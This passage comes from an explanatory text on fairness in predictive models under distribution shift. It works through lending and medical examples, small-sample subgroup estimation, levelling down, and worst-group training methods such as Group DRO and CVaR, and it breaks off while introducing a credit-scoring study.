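| Presentation shift | Not guaranteed | Yes | Not guaranteed | Neither inputs nor outcomes alone |

A tester should not expect equal performance in any of these cases or when two kinds of shift occur together, although it can happen by coincidence.

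The first example with the bands was a covariate shift. Given the band, the group adds no information about default, so one model can be best for both groups.

Under outcome shift, a model that does not use group gives a score between the two groups' actual rates. Suppose the groups are equal in size, and 10% of A's low band and 20% of B's low band default. The model's score for the low band is then 12.7%, which is too high for A and too low for B. Using group as an input, or training a separate model for each group, restores sufficiency. Where the law forbids this, the lender would have to look for other inputs that account for the difference.

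A medical test can illustrate label shift. Suppose a test is positive for 80% of sick people and 10% of healthy people in every group, but 30% of one group is sick and only 5% of another. The test satisfies separation because its error rates are the same in both groups, but it fails sufficiency because a positive result means a 77% chance of disease in the first group and a 30% chance in the second.

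If a model is given each person's group, it can correct for this. The most accurate yes-or-no prediction for the second group is that nobody is sick, since even people who test positive are probably healthy. That cuts the group's error rate from 10.5% to 5%, but the model now detects none of the group's sick members, while it still detects 80% of those in the first group. Few doctors would want that model, because missing a disease usually does more harm than a false alarm.

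In a presentation shift, the disease is equally common in both groups but produces different symptoms. If it causes fever in 80% of patients in one group and 40% in the other, a model that relies on fever will miss more cases in the second group, even if group membership is one of its inputs. Adding a blood test might help, but more temperature records would not.

### Selection into the data

These results assume that the data represent the people on whom the lender or hospital will use the model. Pfohl and colleagues also consider data that include some people and leave out others, with consequences that depend on what determines inclusion:

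- If inclusion depends only on the inputs or the group, the best predictor that uses group remains accurate in the full population.
- If it depends only on the outcome, scores are wrong by the same amount in every group. Suppose a dataset keeps all defaulters but only half of the people who repaid. A true risk of 10% then looks like 18%. The score means the same in both groups, so sufficiency holds, but the score overstates the risk.
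- If it depends on both the outcome and the group, even sufficiency can fail. When the dataset leaves out half of the repayers in A but none in B, a score of 18% means a true risk of 10% in A and 18% in B.

Testing on records held back from the same dataset will not reveal the last two problems, because those records have the same omissions. Loan records that leave out refused applicants can have these problems, and the tester then needs outside data or an explicit assumption about who is missing.

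### Results on simulated and census data

Pfohl and colleagues checked the theory on simulated data, where they knew the true causes. For each kind of shift, they generated 70,000 cases, trained models on 50,000 of them and tested on the rest. The results generally matched the predictions. Conditioning on the inputs explained differences in average loss under covariate shift but not under the other kinds, with one exception described below. Conditioning on the outcome explained the differences only under label shift, and only for models that did not use group.

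They then used census survey records from California for two prediction tasks, with groups defined by race and ethnicity. The first used about 950,000 records to predict whether a working adult earned more than $50,000. The second used about 730,000 records to predict whether a person with a low income had public health insurance.

In the income task, the inputs explained much of the difference in performance between groups, and adding race and ethnicity improved predictions only slightly. Adding them in the insurance task improved predictions for nearly every group, and the other inputs generally did not explain the differences in performance. People with the same recorded age, schooling, disability and so on evidently had different chances of being insured. The results can therefore rule out a pure covariate shift for insurance, but they cannot identify what caused the difference, because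 nobody knows the full causal diagram behind these records.

Pfohl and colleagues combined American Indians, Alaska Natives, Native Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders into one group of 8,910 people, less than 1% of the income data. The income model's scores meant something different for this group than for others. Adding group membership as an input did not fix this, but training a separate model for the group did. The researchers suggest that the model trained on everyone may have fitted the group poorly because its members were underrepresented, a kind of failure that retraining can help fix.

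### Poor models can pass

Reweighting the test data by its inputs cannot distinguish a good model from a bad one. Suppose the lender's model predicts default for everyone in the high band. It is then wrong for 60% of that band, which raises the error to 20% in A and 45% in B. Reweighting B to A's mix lowers B's error to 20%, and the gap disappears again. Yet the model makes avoidable mistakes on 14% of B and only 4% of A. The tester can find these mistakes only by comparing the model with a better one, for example by training a more flexible model or one for B alone.

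The exception in the simulations has a similar weakness. When two groups have almost no inputs in common, almost everyone who resembles a group's members belongs to that group, so the reweighted population consists almost entirely of the group itself. T is then close to zero however badly the model performs. A zero is therefore least informative for a rare group whose files lie far from everyone else's. Before relying on T, the tester should check how many people from other groups contribute to the comparison.

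A sufficiency test gives some evidence of how well a model fits. *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning* (2018) relates a model's sufficiency gap to how far its loss exceeds the best possible loss. In its experiments, more training data reduced both, while removing inputs increased both. A model trained in the ordinary way therefore tends to satisfy sufficiency if it is flexible enough, it has enough training examples, and its inputs roughly reveal the group. A large sufficiency gap suggests that one of these conditions is not met. A small gap is weaker evidence of a good fit, because poorly fitted models can also satisfy sufficiency.

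### When the recorded outcome is the wrong one

All of these tests compare predictions with a recorded outcome. *Domain Adaptation meets Individual Fairness. And they get along* (Mukherjee, Yurochkin and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two ways distribution shift leads to bias. One is underrepresentation, which the paper treats as covariate shift. The other is label choice bias, where the model predicts the wrong target. The paper treats this as a kind of outcome shift, because the records relate a person's inputs to one outcome while the decision concerns another. A test that uses the recorded outcome can detect only the bias from underrepresentation.

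The best-known example comes from American health care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied a commercial model that hospitals used to choose patients for a programme of extra care, with dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The programme was for people with complex health needs, but the model predicted patients' medical costs. The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large hospital.

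The model passed the sufficiency test for predicting costs. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995. But the model failed badly as a measure of health. At the score that led to automatic enrolment, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. The health system spent $1,801 less a year on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of conditions, so an accurate prediction of cost understated Black patients' needs. If the selection had treated equally sick patients alike, the Black share of those enrolled automatically would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

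Testing the model at other hospitals would probably not have exposed the problem if the testers had still compared its predictions with costs. When the manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients nationwide, the model still predicted costs accurately but showed the same bias in health.

Changing the target helped far more than a new training method would have. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three models in the same way, each to predict a different outcome, and looked at the 3% of patients with the highest scores from each model. Black patients made up 14.1% of this group when the model predicted total costs, 21.0% when it predicted avoidable costs, and 26.7% when it predicted active chronic conditions. They then worked with the manufacturer to try a target that combined health and cost, which reduced the measured bias by 84%.

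A fairness remedy can do harm when the model predicts the wrong target. In *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024) trained a model to predict cost on synthetic data that imitate the original records. Without race as an input, White patients cost more than Black patients with the same score. Adding race closed that gap at the threshold they examined, so the model looked fairer. But it widened the gap in chronic conditions, because the model then predicted lower spending on Black patients.

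The same problem arises when records track the right outcome but miss it more often in one group. Suppose doctors record 90% of heart disease in men and 60% in women. If a score corresponds to an 18% chance of a recorded diagnosis in both groups, the true risk at that score is 20% for men and 30% for women. *On Group Sufficiency Under Label Bias* (Zhang, Salaudeen and Ghassemi, 2025) proves a general version of this result. If recording errors depend only on the true outcome and the group, and differ between groups, a model that satisfies sufficiency for the recorded outcomes will violate it for the true ones, except in special cases where the errors cancel out. If the errors are the same in every group, sufficiency also holds for the true outcomes. The paper also proposes a training method that corrects for the errors, but it needs an estimate of the error rates in each group.

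Errors in a group's recorded outcomes can matter more than a shortage of data. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) compares the two problems by removing members of a disadvantaged group from several datasets and, separately, changing some of the group's positive outcomes to negative ones. Changing outcomes had a considerably larger effect on whether the models recognized positive cases equally well across groups. The errors were artificial, so the comparison provides little evidence about which problem is more common in real records.

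To find a biased target, a tester needs at least one trusted outcome, such as the count of chronic conditions. Mhasawade and colleagues leave open what to do without one. A partial answer is a sensitivity analysis, which estimates how strong an unseen bias would have to be to change the conclusion. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) develops this method for biased outcomes and for selection. In the heart disease example, suppose a tester would accept a true risk of up to 25% for women with a score of 18%. The score is acceptable if doctors record at least 72% of women's cases, since 18 / 0.72 = 25. Someone who knows the clinic can judge whether 72% is plausible.

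Chicago Booth's *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (2021) advises testers to write down, before they look at any data, what an ideal model would predict. It adds that choosing what the model should predict expresses values.

### Who should receive the loan or treatment

Even predicting the right outcome exactly doesn't settle who should get help. *Fairness On The Ground* (2021) separates fairness in implementation, which concerns how well a system performs for different groups, from fairness in the design of products and policies. Shift tests are useful for the first, but a perfectly robust model can still be used to carry out an unfair policy.

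In the example with two bands, a lender that refuses the high band turns away 20% of A and 70% of B. The scores are exact, but they don't determine whether the lender should refuse these people, charge them more or offer smaller loans. That depends on what a default costs the borrower and the lender, and on what the lender owes to people whom earlier discrimination left poorer.

Another difficulty in medicine is that the patients at greatest risk may not benefit most from treatment. Suppose a treatment lowers one patient's risk of death from 60% to 58% and another's from 20% to 10%. If only one place is available, ranking by risk gives it to the first patient, even though the second would benefit much more. The programme that Obermeyer and colleagues studied was based on the assumption that those with the greatest needs would benefit most. Pfohl and colleagues restrict their analysis to cases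 where accurate prediction for every group serves the fairness goal. They argue that it does when benefit rises with risk and there are enough places for everyone who qualifies, but they warn against taking this for granted.

### Can adjusting for differences excuse injustice?

Critics can object that weighted evaluation hides injustice. If B's members are mostly in the high band because employers paid them less or banks refused their parents mortgages, then matching the groups by band removes the effects of that injustice from the comparison. A lender can then report a gap of zero even though 31% of its predictions for B are wrong.

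*Promises and Challenges of Causality for Ethical Machine Learning* (2022) discusses a deeper version of this objection, about what a social group is. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann criticize causal diagrams that show a category such as race as a single isolated point, because they think many complex features make up the category. If neighbourhood, schooling and wealth are part of what race means in a society, comparing people of different races who match on all three leaves out much of what the comparison was meant to examine. The diagrams also rest on assumptions that data cannot confirm, and small mistakes in those assumptions can change the conclusion.

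The adjusted figure has a narrower use than the critics fear. The lender can use it to judge whether retraining could remove the gap, but not whether the gap is acceptable. Pfohl and colleagues recommend weighted evaluations in addition to ordinary comparisons between groups, so the 31% should stay in the report beside the adjusted 16%. The diagnosis can also draw attention to the injustice. If the bands explain the whole gap, the people in B need better pay, better loan terms or records that reveal more about them, and a lender that only retrains its model will not help them.

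This reply works only if the lender publishes both figures and did not create the difference it adjusts for. Suppose it charges the high band 30% interest, and these payments raise the band's default rate from 25% to 40%. The band then partly reflects the lender's own policy, so matching on it hides that policy's effect. Before choosing what to condition on, the tester should ask which inputs and outcomes the lender or hospital has influenced.

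## Measuring the worst-served group with small samples

A tester can only estimate a group's error rate from a sample, and samples of rare groups are small, so the estimates are noisy. Picking the highest of many noisy estimates tends to overstate the worst group's error rate. The tester should therefore choose the groups, the measure and the minimum sample size before looking at any results, report an uncertainty interval with every estimate, and check the apparent worst group on fresh data.

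### Choosing groups in advance

A report that covers one characteristic at a time can miss large gaps. Suppose a lender's model is wrong about 10% of young men and older women, but 30% of young women and older men. If the four groups are equal in size, the error rate is 20% for men, women, younger people and older people, so separate reports on age and sex would show no gap.

Testing every combination of characteristics is rarely possible. Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, calculate that three yes-or-no characteristics, three gender categories, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities produce 2,592 groups. Even a few characteristics can leave some groups with very little data. *Beyond Demographic Balance* (2026) tests models that predict deaths in hospital and divides the patients into 30 groups by ethnicity, gender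 and insurance. The groups had between 9 and 817 patients, with medians of 45.5 patients and five deaths per group.

The tester therefore needs a short list of groups, based on who was rare in the training data and whom a mistake would hurt. A lender might list age bands, sex, recent immigrants and people with little credit history, plus one or two combinations such as immigrants under 30. Very broad categories are a poor choice because performance can vary widely within them. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones et al., 2025) cites research on clinical risk models whose performance often varied more within four common ethnic categories than between them.

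The list should also include technical features of the records, because a performance gap between two groups may have a cause other than group membership. Alloula and colleagues describe a chest X-ray model that worked better for one sex. Rebalancing the training data by sex did not help. Later research found that men and women differed in how often their X-rays showed chest drains and ECG wires, which the model had used as signs of disease. When researchers balanced the test data for these objects, the model performed equally well for both sexes.

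Alloula and colleagues simulated this case in four datasets by making a misleading feature match the outcome more often in one group than in the other. Retraining with those two groups gave the worse-served group an average accuracy of 69.4% across two reweighting methods, slightly below the 70.5% from ordinary training. Retraining with groups based on the misleading feature and the outcome raised the average to 77.9%. So the best groups for measuring harm may not be the best ones to use in retraining. Some methods infer groups from a model's errors, and others train without group labels, but testers still need labels to find out whom the model serves badly.

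### A measure that fits the harm

The measure should show how often the model makes the mistake that hurts people. For cancer screening, this is usually recall, the share of people with the disease whom the model detects. For lending, it might be the refusal rate among applicants who would have repaid.

This choice also determines how much data the tester has. If five patients in a group of 100 die, the estimate of recall uses only those five. If the model flagged four of them, recall is 80%, but the 95% interval runs from 28% to over 99%. *Beyond Demographic Balance* limits its main comparison to groups with at least 100 patients and five deaths, and still warns that recall is imprecise for a group with exactly five deaths.

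Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, add that auditors can hide bias by reporting only the most favourable measure, and advise them to report every measure they test.

### Intervals and minimum samples

For an error rate p in a sample of n people, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p) / n),

and the usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of p. With 100 people and an error rate of 20%, the standard error is 4 percentage points and the interval runs from about 12% to 28%. Halving its width would take 400 people.

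The formula is unreliable for very small groups. If a model makes no mistakes on 30 people, the formula gives an interval of 0% to 0% for the error rate. The exact Clopper–Pearson method, which Gardner and colleagues used in their comparison of models, gives 0% to 12%. Simulations in *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) confirm that intervals from the standard approximation miss the true value too often in small groups. The software toolbox *meval* (2025) switches to a different method for AUC when a group has 50 people or fewer.

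The minimum sample size depends on the question. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 10% and 20%, a tester needs about 200 people in each group. Ferrara and colleagues calculate how large a group must be before a test could show that a lender refuses its members unusually often. If the lender refuses 30% of all applicants, a group of ten would need at least six refusals. If it refuses 90%, the group would need at least 35 members, even if the lender refused them all.

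Ferrara and colleagues also compared their test with a fixed rule that flags any difference above 10 percentage points in the rate of favourable decisions. Across 20 random splits of criminal justice records, the fixed rule flagged a violation for one small group about half the time, while their test never did. This stability is an improvement, but it does not show that the model treated the group equally, because the sample was too small to tell.

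*Subgroup Validity in Machine Learning for Echocardiogram Data* (2025) has the same problem with heart ultrasound data. One model appeared to work better for White patients than for Black or Asian patients, but the samples were too small for the difference to be statistically significant. Groups below the minimum should stay in the report, marked as unmeasured. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, warn that leaving them out can further marginalize already marginalized people.

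### Why the worst group looks worse than it is

Suppose ten groups of 100 people all have a true error rate of 20%. The highest of ten independent estimates will on average be about 1.54 standard errors too high, or 6 points. By chance alone, the group that looks worst will therefore have a measured error rate of about 26%, and the group that looks best will have one of about 14%. That is a gap of about 12 points between groups that the model serves equally well. With 25 people in each group, the false gap would be about 25 points.

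Lum and colleagues examined six common ways to summarize differences between groups, including the gap between best and worst, and found that all of them overstate the true differences. For the variance of the groups' error rates, they derive the size of the overstatement:

expected observed variance = true variance + average squared standard error.

In the example the squared standard error is 4² = 16, so groups with equal true error rates would produce an observed variance of about 16. If the tester observes 25, the best estimate of the true variance is 25 − 16 = 9, so the groups' true error rates typically lie about 3 points from their average.

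As a result, a characteristic with many small categories, such as language, can look like a bigger source of unfairness than one with a few large categories, such as sex, even if the true differences are the same.

Bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data, makes the problem worse because each draw adds more noise. Lum and colleagues simulated 100 equally well-served groups 1,000 times, so the true variance between groups was zero. None of the ordinary 95% bootstrap intervals included zero, but intervals that subtracted the noise from both the original sampling and the resampling included it more than 99% of the time. On census data, differences in recall between racial groups and between age groups appeared significant before the correction but not after it.

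The simplest safeguard is to measure the worst group's error rate again in new data. In the example with ten groups, the group that showed 26% would average 20% in a new sample. A tester with no new data can find the worst group in one half of the sample and measure its error rate in the other half. This makes the estimate less precise, because the interval for 50 people is about 11 points on either side instead of 8. The check is especially important with tools such as *meval*, which selects subgroups to display by the size and statistical significance of their differences.

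### Many comparisons and pooled estimates

Testing many groups also produces false alarms. If ten independent groups are all equally well served and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 40%. With 2,592 groups, the tester should expect about 130 false alarms.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests. For ten groups, this widens the interval around a 20% error rate from 12–28% to 9–31%. The correction is stricter than necessary when groups overlap, as women and women under 30 do. Himmelreich and colleagues point to a method by Cherian and Candès that uses bootstrapping to set bounds for many subgroups at once.

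Pooling, or shrinkage, reduces noise by moving each group's estimate towards the overall rate:

pooled estimate = w × group's rate + (1 − w) × overall rate,

where w = true variance / (true variance + squared standard error).

Suppose the true variance is 9, as above, and a group of 100 people has an observed error rate of 30% when the overall rate is 20%. Then w = 9 / (9 + 16) = 0.36, and the pooled estimate is 23.6%. For a group of 1,000 with the same observed rate, w is 0.85 and the estimate is 28.5%.

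Pooled estimates are more accurate on average, but they can be wrong for the group the tester is looking for. If the model fails 30% of a small group, pooling makes the failure rate look lower. The report should give the group's own rate and interval beside the pooled figure.

Records without known outcomes can also help. *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (2025) estimates how likely each outcome is for a given set of model scores, then uses these probabilities to fill in missing outcomes. On hospital data, compared with using only the records with known outcomes, this reduced the error in performance estimates by a factor of 5.3 for groups defined by sex, 2.6 for race and 2.4 for age. However, because the method applies the same probabilities to everyone with the same scores, it could miss a failure of sufficiency, in which those scores carry a different risk for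 one group.

### Closing the gap without helping anyone

Once the estimates are reliable, the tester has to decide what counts as an improvement. The table compares an original model with three invented alternatives.

| Model | Error in group A | Error in group B | Fairness gap | Worst-group error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10% | 20% | 10 points | 20% |
| First alternative | 20% | 20% | 0 points | 20% |
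| Second alternative | 13% | 16% | 3 points | 16% |
| Third alternative | 5% | 18% | 13 points | 18% |

A tester who looks only at the gap would choose the first alternative, which helps nobody. Critics call this levelling down. The same tester would reject the third, although it is better than the original for everyone. A tester who uses worst-group error would choose the second, which helps B but makes results somewhat worse for A.

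Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, explain why developers can end up levelling down without intending to. Recall can be equal at 90% for both groups or at 50% for both, and developers usually choose the most accurate model that meets the requirement. Changing recall by reversing the model's least confident predictions loses the least accuracy, because many of those predictions are wrong anyway. The most accurate solution therefore detects more cases in the worse-served group and fewer in the better-served one. In cancer screening, this means telling some people whom the model had flagged that they are at low risk, only to equalize recall between the groups.

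When Mittelstadt and colleagues ran standard examples from two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, the gap between groups narrowed partly because results got worse for the better-served group. They note that such losses are easy to overlook because fairness reports often give only this gap.

Fairness methods sometimes make results worse for both groups. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (Tan, Hu and Zhang, 2026) compared them with carefully tuned ordinary training on seven image datasets. A method that penalizes gaps directly made results worse for both groups on five of the seven, as did Group DRO, whose objective is to help the worst group. On images of skin lesions, another gap-reducing method cut the difference in AUC between younger and older patients from 0.041 to 0.031, but AUC fell from 0.847 to 0.803 for the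 worse-served group and from 0.888 to 0.834 for the better-served group.

Tan and colleagues had more success training on randomly altered copies of the images, a method not designed for fairness. By their count, it improved results for both groups on all seven datasets. Yet on the skin images the gap grew from 0.041 to 0.050, because almost all the gain went to the group that was already better served.

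A method can make results worse for the better-served group without levelling down, as long as the worse-served group gains. *Understanding-informed Bias Mitigation for Fair CMR Segmentation* (2025) tested models that outline the heart in MRI scans. Training with Group DRO and more scans from Black people improved the results for Black people but made them somewhat worse for White people. People can reasonably disagree about whether this trade-off is worthwhile.

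### Why gaps still matter

In *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) distinguish research that enforces equality between groups from research that tries to maximize performance for each group. They think levelling down is likely to be unacceptable in medical diagnosis, where a missed disease harms the patient whatever happens to other groups.

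The gap is still useful as a warning. Mittelstadt and colleagues object to using it to choose a model, but they accept it as a sign that a system may be harming groups in different ways. A weighted evaluation can then help the tester find the cause.

Gaps between groups also matter in themselves when people compete for something scarce. Suppose a hospital has 75 places in a care programme, and each of two groups has 100 patients who need one. If a model detects 90 of these patients in the first group and 60 in the second, and the hospital fills its places at random from those detected, the first group will receive about 45 places and the second about 30. If the model detected 60 in each group, each would receive about 37 or 38. Lowering detection in the first group would therefore help the second, but only because there are too few places for everyone detected.

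For most other cases, Mittelstadt and colleagues propose a minimum standard for every group, such as recall of at least 85%. Himmelreich and colleagues also prefer to ask whether a model works well enough for everyone rather than whether it works equally well. They criticize a measure by Kearns and colleagues that multiplies each group's gap by its share of the population. If the limit is one percentage point, a group that makes up less than 1% of the population can never fail the test, even if the model is wrong about every member.

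With a small sample, the result can depend on who has the burden of proof. Suppose the highest acceptable error rate is 25%, and the tester observes 20% among 100 people. The limits that Himmelreich and colleagues use, 1.64 standard errors on either side, are 13.4% and 26.6%. The model passes if the tester must show that it is unacceptable, because the true rate could easily be below 25%, but it fails if the lender must show that it is acceptable, because the true rate could also be above 25%. With 200 people and the same observed rate, the upper limit would be 24.6%, and the model would pass in both cases.

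A rule that presumes a model is acceptable can reward a lender for collecting little data about a group. This incentive did not appear when Himmelreich and colleagues simulated data collection on 18 benchmark datasets, because scores under both rules tended to rise as the data grew. Putting the burden of proof on the lender gives it a clearer reason to collect more data. But the model would then fail for a group with only 50 people in the sample and an observed error rate of 20%, and the lender would need another way to assess the group's members, such as manual review, until it had more evidence.

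## Training for the worst-served group

When a tester finds a group that a model serves badly, developers can retrain the model so that the group counts for more. They can change how often each group's records appear in training, raise a group's weight while its loss is high, or concentrate on the people with the highest losses, whatever their group. All three methods came from robustness research or closely resemble methods used there. On credit and health records, choosing a better type of model has often helped the worst-served group at least as much as these methods.

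### Resampling

Resampling changes how often each group's records appear in training. Suppose a lender has 9,500 records from a large group and 500 from a small one. It can oversample the small group by using each of its records 19 times as often, or undersample the large group by discarding 9,000 of its records. Reweighting multiplies the loss on each small-group record by 19, which gives the same objective as oversampling. All three methods train the model as if the groups were equal in size. Undersampling wastes most of the data, and oversampling makes it easier for a flexible model to memorize the 500 records.

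Balanced training does not necessarily produce the best model for the worst-served group. Suppose that among applicants with identical files, 10% of group A and 30% of group B default. The model does not see the group, so it must give all of them the same score s. If the loss is the squared difference between the score and the outcome (1 for default, 0 for repayment), the average loss in a group with default rate p is

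(s − p)² + p(1 − p).

The first term comes from a wrong score, and the second remains even when the score is exact.

| Training | Score | Loss in A | Loss in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with A at 95% of records | 11% | 0.090 | 0.246 |
| Balanced | 20% | 0.100 | 0.220 |
| For the worst-served group | 30% | 0.130 | 0.210 |

Training for the worst-served group raises the score from 20% to 30%, B's default rate, because B has the higher loss at every score from 10% to 30%. This lowers B's loss by 0.01 and raises A's by 0.03. It also makes the score three times A's true risk, so a lender that refuses everyone above 25% would now refuse these applicants from A. B's loss stays high because its outcomes are harder to predict. If training instead compared each group's loss with the lowest achievable for that group, the score would be 20%, but the tester would have to estimate those lowest losses.

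### How Group DRO sets the weights

Group DRO, which minimizes the loss of the worst-served group, adjusts the weights during training. It alternates between two steps. The first multiplies each group's weight q by the exponential of its loss L, then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1:

new q₁ = q₁ exp(ηL₁) / [q₁ exp(ηL₁) + … + qₘ exp(ηLₘ)],

and likewise for the other groups. The step size η controls how fast the weights move. The second step changes the model slightly to reduce the weighted loss.

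Suppose two groups start with weights of 0.5, their losses are 0.2 and 0.6, and η is 1. The exponentials of the losses are 1.22 and 1.82, so the new weights are 0.40 and 0.60. If the losses stayed the same, the weights would be 0.31 and 0.69 after two rounds and 0.02 and 0.98 after ten. Normally the second group's loss falls as its weight grows, and the weights stop moving if the two losses become equal.

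An earlier algorithm used only the group with the highest loss in each round. Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings and introduced the gradual update, which adds less than 5% to training time.

They also examined whether fixed weights could replace Group DRO. For models with convex losses, such as logistic regression, the model with the lowest worst-group loss is one of the solutions under some fixed weighting, but finding that weighting is as hard as solving the Group DRO problem. For neural networks, a suitable weighting may not exist. In a constructed example with two data points, Group DRO reaches a worst-case loss of 0.6, while every fixed weighting leaves it at 1.0.

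### Why memorizing the training data defeats the method

A large neural network can fit every training example, including those from rare groups. Each group's training loss is then close to zero, and since exp(0) = 1, the group weights in Group DRO stop changing. A network with no training loss is already optimal for both ordinary training and Group DRO, even if it does badly on new members of a rare group.

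Sagawa and colleagues demonstrated this in 2019 with Waterbirds, their set of photographs of birds pasted onto new backgrounds. Most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land, so a network can score well by using the background. Only 56 of the 4,795 training photographs show waterbirds against land.

To stop the network from memorizing these photographs, the researchers used regularization, which limits how closely a model can fit its training data. One form penalizes large parameters and another stops training early. The table gives accuracy on new photographs.

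| Regularization | Average, ordinary training | Average, Group DRO | Worst group, ordinary training | Worst group, Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97.3% | 97.4% | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Strong penalty | 95.7% | 96.6% | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Early stopping | 93.8% | 93.2% | 6.7% | 86.0% |

Regularization alone made the worst group's results much worse. A network that cannot fit every example has to make some errors, and ordinary training puts them where they raise the average loss least. Under standard settings, group DRO helped only modestly on one dataset and not at all on the other, the celebrity photographs. Combining regularization with group DRO worked well on both.

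Small groups still lost more accuracy than large ones between training and new photographs. To compensate, Sagawa and colleagues added C / √n to the loss of a group with n examples. With C = 2, the value that worked best on Waterbirds, this adds 0.27 to the loss of the group of 56 photographs of waterbirds on land, while it would add 0.03 for a group of 3,600. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

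Balanced sampling achieved most of the same gain. After tuning, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 63.7% with ordinary training, 88.0% with balanced sampling and 91.4% with Group DRO. In a third task, judging whether one sentence contradicts another, balanced sampling did slightly worse than ordinary training (64.8% against 66.4%), while Group DRO reached 77.7%. Some groups were harder to fit than others, so group size was a poor guide to the weight each one needed.

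Waterbirds is an easy case for these methods because it has one misleading cue, which the researchers knew and used to define the groups. A lender that groups applicants by age cannot be sure that its groups match whatever misleads the model.

### Training without group labels

Many lenders do not record race, and developers may not know about some groups. They can still protect these groups by training the model to reduce its highest losses. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level α is the average loss among the share α of people with the highest losses. Suppose that among ten applicants, eight have a loss of 0.1, one has 0.5 and one has 0.9. The average is 0.22, but CVaR at 20% is 0.7, the average of the two highest. No group containing at least 20% of these applicants can have an average loss above 0.7, so lowering CVaR lowers this limit for every such group.

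Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, use a related method that minimizes the loss under the worst distribution within a chosen chi-square distance of the training data. This distance grows as the distribution weights some records much more heavily than others. In practice, training ignores losses below a threshold and squares the excess above it. With a threshold of 0.5, a loss of 0.6 counts as 0.01 and a loss of 0.9 counts as 0.16, or 16 times as much. To protect any group that makes up at least a share α of the data, they set the distance to (1/α − 1)². That is 16 for a group of 20% and 361 for a group of 5%, so protecting smaller groups requires training against far more extreme distributions.

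Their main concern was that a badly served group can disappear from the data. In a simulation, two groups began with equal numbers of users and similar accuracy. Chance differences in accuracy caused slightly more users from one group to leave. The next model was then less accurate for that group, and after 500 rounds almost none of its members remained. Training for the worst-case distribution kept accuracy at about 80%.

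They also tested text autocompletion with 1,000 online workers, who retyped tweets written in either African-American English or Standard American English and said whether they would keep using the system. When the researchers projected these answers over time, the new method raised retention for the minority dialect from 70% to 85% and median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, with small losses for the majority dialect. The researchers assigned the tweets, so the answers only approximate those of people who write in each dialect.

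Hashimoto and colleagues call their method unsuitable for loans. The people with high losses may not belong to the groups that have suffered discrimination. Some may have high losses only because their records are wrong. If a credit bureau lists a repaid loan as a default, the method gives that mistake extra influence.

The ceiling can also be too loose to be useful, especially for yes-or-no errors. In the earlier example, a lender's model was wrong about 8.8% of people overall and 24% of a group that made up 5% of the data. The worst 5% consists entirely of people the model got wrong, so CVaR is 100%. Any model with an overall error rate above 5% would get the same result.

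Another approach is to infer groups from the data and apply Group DRO to them. Creager and colleagues infer groups that expose the weaknesses of an ordinary model.

### Tests on credit and health records

Gardner and colleagues tested whether these methods help on tabular data, where each row is a person and each column a fact about them. They compared 17 types of model in more than 340,000 configurations on eight datasets. One dataset had 1,000 German credit records, and another had 175,745 US health survey records for predicting diabetes. They divided the people in each dataset into four groups using two attributes with two values each, such as age band and sex.

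The strongest models were tree ensembles trained without any fairness or robustness objective. A decision tree sorts people by a series of simple splits, such as whether income exceeds a certain amount, and an ensemble combines many trees. XGBoost, a widely used version, builds each new tree to correct the errors of the earlier ones. Tree ensembles matched or beat the robust and fairness-enhancing methods on overall accuracy, worst-group accuracy and the accuracy gap. On three of the four largest datasets, XGBoost was significantly better than Group DRO and chi-square DRO both overall and for the worst group.

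Another method had the highest worst-group accuracy in only two cases. A version of CVaR training did best on census incomes, and a fairness method on community crime rates. Neither difference was statistically significant.

The robust models' performance also depended heavily on how the developer chose their configurations. When Gardner and colleagues picked the configuration with the lowest CVaR loss instead of the highest accuracy, worst-group accuracy fell significantly for Group DRO and chi-square DRO but barely changed for XGBoost. Developers should therefore select models by the measure that matters in use, even if training minimizes a different one.

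On the largest dataset, chi-square DRO took much longer to train than XGBoost. The 12,000 XGBoost configurations took one day on an ordinary processor, or about 7 seconds each. The 3,250 chi-square DRO configurations took 58 days of graphics-processor time, or about 26 minutes each.

Group DRO needs a model that training can adjust in small steps, so the study applied it to neural networks, which often do worse than trees on tabular data. Because the comparison changed both the model and the objective, the results do not show that the robust objectives are useless. Gardner and colleagues suggest that trees may handle differences between groups in tabular data well, or that combining many models may help, but they did not test either explanation.

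Accuracy also counts both kinds of mistake alike, so high worst-group accuracy could hide poor detection of diabetes.

### DRO within logistic regression

In *A Distributionally Robust Optimisation Approach to Fair Credit Scoring*, Casas, Mues and Yu (2024) compared five versions of logistic regression, which lenders still favour because it is easy to explain. The versions were ordinary, regularized, fairness-penalized, robust, and robust with a fairness penalty. They used five public credit datasets, from Germany, Taiwan and three data-science competitions, and treated younger applicants as the protected group.

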